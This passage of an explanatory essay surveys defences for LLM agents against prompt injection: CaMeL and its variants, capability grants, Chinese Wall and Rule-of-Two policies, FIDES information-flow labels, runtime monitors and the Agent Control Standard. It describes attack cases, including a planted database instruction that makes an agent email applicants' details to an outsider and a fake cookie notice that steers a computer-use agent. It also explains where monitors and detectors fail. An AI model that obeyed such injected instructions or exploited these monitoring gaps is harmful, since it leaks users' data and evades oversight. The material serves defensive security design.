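Groups of agents cause a different problem for CaMeL. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested three connected agents that each ran CaMeL without data policies. A coordinator had to get job applicants' details from a database agent and have a notification agent send a summary to a colleague on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction. The coordinator's planner never read the instruction, but the summary carried it into the coordinator's written request to the notification agent. That agent's planner treated the whole request as trusted and added a step that emailed the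 applicants' details to an outsider.

The fix sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels, so the receiving planner never reads the data. On the benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent, and 0.0% with the two channels. The benchmark's attacks therefore rarely exploited the gap, and the three-agent demonstration is better evidence that the gap matters.

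CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks CaMeL's plan before any tool runs. For example, a company may require approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL would detect a missing approval only when it reached the disconnection, perhaps after a long investigation. CaMeLoT detects it beforehand and gives the planner the path that breaks the rule, so the planner can repair the plan. Because CaMeLoT accounts for any number of loop iterations, it can also reject some safe plans.

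Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted the design in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner cannot see the screen, so it has to plan for pop-ups and failed clicks in advance. Its plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with five on AgentDojo. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could not add actions to the plan, but could use a fake cookie notice to steer the agent into a branch of the plan that clicked the notice and opened a malicious site.

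### Objections and replies

Someone still has to decide which references to grant. Granting too many recreates ambient authority, but an agent with too few can't do its work. Two of CapScope's seven failed repairs happened because the model that predicted the permissions left out the right to edit the source code. Capabilities let a company make this decision before the agent reads anything an attacker could have written, though they don't make the decision easier. Sometimes the user has already made it, as when the employee selects a thread and asks for a reply.

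*LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (2026) proposes dividing the decision about which capabilities to grant an agent among the user's intent, the workflow's instructions, the tool definitions and the running system. Each may fill in only certain parts of a grant, and none can widen what the user authorised. A document could then supply a figure for an email without also determining the recipient.

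Open-ended tasks are harder because the agent has to discover what it needs, as the assistant did when it found the paper supplier's contract and the address of the supplier's contracts desk. A search tool could return references instead of names, and the employee could limit the search to that supplier's files. For the new address, the program could ask the employee to approve one more reference. The agent could then still discover what it needs, but the employee would have to answer an extra question.

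Fixing the plan in advance does not work when the untrusted text is supposed to determine the steps, as with a to-do list that arrives by email. Foerster and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of two-model designs. In one of Garby and colleagues' tests, the user asked CaMeL to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner wrote a loop that could call whichever tool the file named. With CaMeL's policies turned off, an attacker could control the agent through this supposedly fixed plan. A 2025 paper that Willison discusses in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* describes patterns that constrain agents "to explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks".

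Capabilities are harder to use in practice because mail services and databases issue broad tokens, not references to one thread. A company can put its own software in front of the service, as SecureClaw does, so that only this software has the token and the model receives references. The software still runs on ambient authority, but it is ordinary code that does not take instructions from emails. The protection fails if the agent also has a shell on a computer where the token is stored. *Don't Prompt Your Agents. Equip Them* recommends giving agents dedicated accounts, never a person's own, which limits the damage if the token leaks. Hardy was sceptical of adding capabilities to traditional mechanisms, and reported that systems which did so sometimes combined the disadvantages of both.

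Finally, an agent can misuse two legitimate capabilities by combining them, such as by reading the rival's quote with one and sending it to the more expensive supplier with the other. Bouras and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in CapScope, where a permitted read followed by a permitted write can still move data.

SecureClaw partly addresses this problem, because each reference ID also records where the stored document may go. The assistant could not attach the rival's quote to the email. But if the gateway's summary for the model includes the amount, the model can still type it into the message. To prevent this, the check on the email has to take into account that the assistant has already read the rival's price.

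## Rules that take account of earlier actions

Under a sequence rule, whether a tool call is allowed depends on what the agent has already read or done. For example, if the software records what the assistant reads, a check on the assistant's email can take that into account. Financial firms applied such a rule to their staff long before AI agents existed.

### The Chinese Wall

A market analyst who advises one oil company must not have inside knowledge of a competitor. Brewer and Nash modeled this rule mathematically in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989). Their model groups a firm's files by client company and puts competing companies in the same conflict class. A new analyst may open any client's files. Once the analyst has opened one oil company's files, the system refuses access to those of competing oil companies but still allows access to a bank's.

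If *y*(*o*) is the company that file *o* concerns and *x*(*o*) is its conflict class, an analyst may open *o* only if every file *o′* they have already opened satisfies

*y*(*o*) = *y*(*o′*) or *x*(*o*) ≠ *x*(*o′*)

The system therefore has to store a table of who has opened what.

A separate rule covers writing. Suppose one analyst has access to Oil Company A and the bank, and another to Oil Company B and the bank. If the first copies Oil Company A's plans into the bank's files, the second can read them there. Brewer and Nash therefore let people write to a company's files only if they can't read confidential files about any other company.

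This policy would prevent the office assistant from leaking the rival's price, but only by stopping it from opening both quotes, so it could not compare them. For comparisons, Brewer and Nash suggest disguising the data so that nobody can tell which company it came from. They note that this requires enough data to hide the source. Two quotes are too few. A better rule for the purchasing department would let the assistant read both quotes and restrict what it sends afterwards.

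### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) restricts combinations of powers instead of combinations of files. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change the state of a system or communicate externally.

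The list resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but C also covers changes such as deleting records, so the rule applies to damage as well as theft. An agent that needs all three has to either start a new session with an empty context or work under supervision, such as human approval.

In Meta's example, an email assistant receives spam with instructions to forward the user's inbox. The developer can let the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, deny it access to real private data, or require a person to check drafts to untrusted recipients before they are sent.

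Whether an action is allowed depends on the agent's history if the agent's two properties change partway through a session, but not if the developer fixes them in advance. In Meta's example, an agent first browses the internet without access to private data, then gains access to internal systems and loses the ability to communicate. The switch has to be one-way because the context still contains whatever the agent read online.

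The rule is easy to apply but coarse. The office assistant needs all three properties to answer a supplier, so the employee would have to approve its emails. Meta also warns that the rule does not cover an agent's own mistakes, such as revealing the rival's price to a trusted supplier.

### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and updates them at each step. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a Microsoft system called FIDES that does this for agents. Each label records whether the data is trusted and who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people who may read both pieces may read it. If *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the two sets of permitted readers, the result's readers are

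*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂

Brewer and Nash argued that the military label system of their time could not fully express the Chinese Wall, because it fixed each person's clearance in advance and kept no record of what they had opened. *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls* (Sandhu, 1992) nevertheless treated the policy as a problem of labels and information flow. In FIDES, the label on the agent's context changes as the agent reads, so it summarises the history that Brewer and Nash stored in a table.

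The basic version of the loop works as follows:

1. The program labels the user's request as trusted and public.
2. When a tool returns a result, the program combines the result's label with the label of the context.
3. The program gives the model's next output the label of the whole context, because it cannot tell which parts influenced the model.
4. Before a tool runs, ordinary code checks the labels on the call and its arguments against a policy.

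Costa and colleagues give two main policies. One allows a consequential call only if nothing untrusted influenced it. The other allows data to leave only if every recipient may read it. A company can require both, or accept a call that meets either one. *Flowsh* (2026) explains that the looser option lets data go to someone who isn't entitled to it, but only when an attacker could not have influenced the decision.

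### The supplier email, call by call

Suppose Supplier A is cheaper than Supplier B. The employee asks the assistant to compare their quotes and request a better price from the more expensive one. The company uses the policy on recipients. Reading a quote has no outside effect, and *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) notes that calls without such effects can always run.

| Step | Label on the new data | Label on the context afterwards | Verdict |
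|---|---|---|---|
| Employee's request | Trusted; anyone may read | Trusted; anyone may read | None needed |
| Read B's quote | Untrusted; staff and B | Untrusted; staff and B | Allowed |
| Read A's quote | Untrusted; staff and A | Untrusted; staff only | Allowed |
| Email B, mentioning A's price | Untrusted; staff only | Unchanged | Denied, because B is not a permitted reader |

The program would have allowed the message if the assistant had emailed B before opening A's quote, a distinction that a per-call check cannot make.

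But the program also denies harmless emails. If the assistant writes only "Could you offer us a better price?", the message still has the staff-only label, because the model wrote it with both quotes in its context. If the employee then moves on to another task and asks the assistant to confirm a Tuesday delivery with A, the program denies that too, although the message has nothing to do with either price. Combining labels can only add restrictions, so after enough reading the assistant can't write to anyone outside the company.

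Also requiring trusted influence would stop the assistant earlier. Its context becomes untrusted as soon as it reads B's quote, so it could not even reply to B about B's own prices.

### Hiding data from the planner

FIDES limits the spread of labels by keeping some data out of the context. If a tool result would make the context's label more restrictive, the program stores the result in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool, or have a quarantined model extract something from it, as in CaMeL. FIDES can also limit the form of the quarantined model's answer. A yes or no carries at most one bit, so a policy may allow it where it would block free text.

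With these features, the assistant could complete the honest version of the task:

1. The quarantined model drafts a request to each supplier using only that supplier's quote. Staff and B may read the draft for B.
2. The quarantined model compares the quotes and may answer only "A" or "B".
3. The planner reads the answer and sends the matching draft.

As with CaMeL, the draft for B cannot contain A's price, but the choice of recipient still depends on both quotes, so the policy has to make an exception for that single bit. The planner also has to request the draft before reading the answer. Otherwise, the draft would inherit the staff-only label and the program would block it.

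Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table shows the share of tasks that each agent completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

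The researchers counted 152 successful attacks against the ordinary agent without policies, 21 against FIDES with its policies switched off, and none against either agent with policies on. The policy checks therefore provided the guarantee, while hiding data let the agent complete some tasks that those checks would have blocked. Many of the remaining task failures were intended because, as in CaMeL's tests, several banking tasks require the agent to act on an untrusted file.

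On the travel tasks, FIDES did worse than the ordinary agent because the policies allowed many travel tools to run on untrusted data anyway, and GPT-4o often handled the variables badly. With the reasoning model o1, FIDES completed 68% of them. Both models are old, and current ones would probably lose less performance with FIDES.

The result of zero successful attacks depends on correct labels. The researchers marked a data field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but a company can't know which fields future attacks will use. They inferred an email's permitted readers from its sender and recipients, although someone may have shared it more widely. They also hid data only when it was untrusted, not when it was confidential, and left out the limits on answers. The test therefore gives no evidence about the three-step arrangement for the supplier email.

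FIDES tracks only direct flows of data, so which tools an agent calls, and in what order, can still reveal information. Costa and colleagues considered requiring noninterference but judged it too restrictive, because it would in effect forbid any publicly visible change after the agent has read a secret.

### Monitoring the record of calls

A monitor looks for suspicious sequences in the record of an agent's calls, without having to label every piece of data. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) gives examples of harm that a single call rarely reveals. A transfer may be dangerous because of where the payee's details came from, and a deletion may be dangerous because nobody approved it.

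The paper writes its rules in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order and timing of events, and uses an existing program called MonPoly to check them. For example, a company might require that someone approved the deletion of file *f* within the previous ten minutes:

delete(*f*) → ◆[0, 10 min] approved(*f*)

The symbol ◆ means "at some point in the past", and the brackets give the time limit. The verdict is predictable, and the same checker works across applications. But the monitor can apply the rule only if the log records approvals, and it catches only the sequences someone thought to forbid. Existing tests may also lack the necessary details, a problem the paper sets out to examine.

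Other monitors learn what an attack looks like. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) describes several from 2026. ChainWatch uses tool calls to estimate which of six stages an attack has reached. It does this with a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that estimates an unseen state from visible events. StepShield scores monitors on whether and when they detect harm.

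Small samples leave the false-alarm rates of such monitors uncertain. The note-keeping monitor that Wang and colleagues ran against STAC stopped most attacks, but the agent failed one of 18 ordinary tasks, so the true failure rate could be as high as about 24%, at 95% confidence. Pandey and colleagues' running total of disclosures blocked none of 120 harmless runs, so its true false-alarm rate is probably below 2.5%. The running total's task was easier, because it involved enforcing one exact limit rather than recognising attacks in general.

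Test results can also make monitors look more useful than they would be in deployment. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examines how detectors perform when attacks are rare, tools are unfamiliar or the benchmark changes. Most of an accurate detector's alarms are correct when half the runs in a test are attacks, but most would be false in deployment, where attacks are rare.

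Unfamiliar tools cause a different failure. The paper represents a run in several ways, one of which counts how often the agent calls each tool that appeared in the training data. If all the tools are new, every count is zero, and the detector cannot distinguish one such run from another. Another representation uses ten features that do not name tools, such as the length of the run and the share of calls that write data. Those features work with new tools, but the leak to Supplier B would look normal because the legitimate task is the same length and also sends one email.

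### The Agent Control Standard

All these rules need a point in the agent's program where other software can stop a call, and many also need a record of the agent's earlier actions. Microsoft found that development teams were building their own checks, often in code that worked with only one agent framework.

OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* is an attempt to make such checks portable. It defines how agent platforms should provide hooks, points where the platform pauses and consults a separate program before continuing. *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* (Fogel, 2026) dates the first public version, 0.1.0, to May 27. Fogel's employer, Pillar Security, helped found the standard and sells products that use it. In September, OWASP announced that its generative AI project had received the standard as a donation.

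In draft version 0.1.0 of *Agent Control Standard*, the agent's program sends each proposed tool call to a "Guardian Agent", which can allow, deny or modify the call, ask about it, or defer the decision. Every implementation must keep a session history that it can only add to. A rolling hash, a digital fingerprint that depends on all the entries so far, makes later tampering detectable.

A sequence rule can consult this history, but the mandatory core does not include where each piece of data came from. That information is in an optional provenance profile, which the draft calls necessary for FIDES- or CaMeL-style enforcement. The core also recommends, but does not require, a fingerprint of each request's content, so a basic history might prove that the assistant sent an email but not what it wrote.

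A company could therefore buy an agent that meets the core standard and still lack the information needed to stop the email to Supplier B. A guardian may refuse to work with an agent that does not supply provenance. Even with provenance, someone at the company has to decide who may read each quote, because the standard only provides a way to transmit and enforce such decisions.

Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, a separate project with the same initials, defines eight points at which a policy can intervene. Each check is independent of the others, so the agent's program has to supply any earlier calls that the policy needs. Microsoft's worked example uses no history and denies every email to an outside address, which would prevent the office assistant from replying to any supplier.

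The OWASP standard is also at an early stage. An undated roadmap in a copy of its repository, *Agent Control Standard*, lists a sample guardian for version 1 and support for denying and modifying calls within MCP itself for version 3.

### Exceptions, new sessions and other agents

Some messages should be sent even though a label blocks them. The employee may want to tell Supplier B that a competitor is 8% cheaper, which might be acceptable if Supplier A's terms allow it. The program cannot infer this from the labels, so a person has to decide. The program can use the labels to show that person that the message draws on A's quote, which B is not allowed to read. But if labels have spread through the whole session, the employee will see the same warning on messages about harmless delivery dates and may start approving everything.

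Starting a new session clears the context and its labels. Meta's rule relies on such a restart when an agent needs all three properties. The restart is safe only if nothing confidential or untrusted passes into the new session without its label. Brewer and Nash warned of a similar loophole in 1989. If a system treated each process as a separate person, one user could open files from two competing companies by using two processes.

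An agent can create the same loophole by saving notes. For example, the assistant might write "A is 8% cheaper" in a shared file, and a later session might read the note before emailing B. FIDES labels the data that tools write as well as the data they return, so the note could keep its staff-only label. This requires the developer to declare what each tool writes and the file system to store the label until the next session. An attacker's instructions can also reach a later session if the assistant copies them into a note and that session treats the company's own notes as trusted.

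Labels also have to stay with any work that one agent hands to another. The draft standard includes hooks for starting and stopping a subagent, where a guardian could inspect what passes between the two agents. But a supplier's agent doesn't have to follow the purchasing company's labels once it receives the data. These controls also cover only the agent, so the employee, who can read both quotes, could still type the rival's price into an email.
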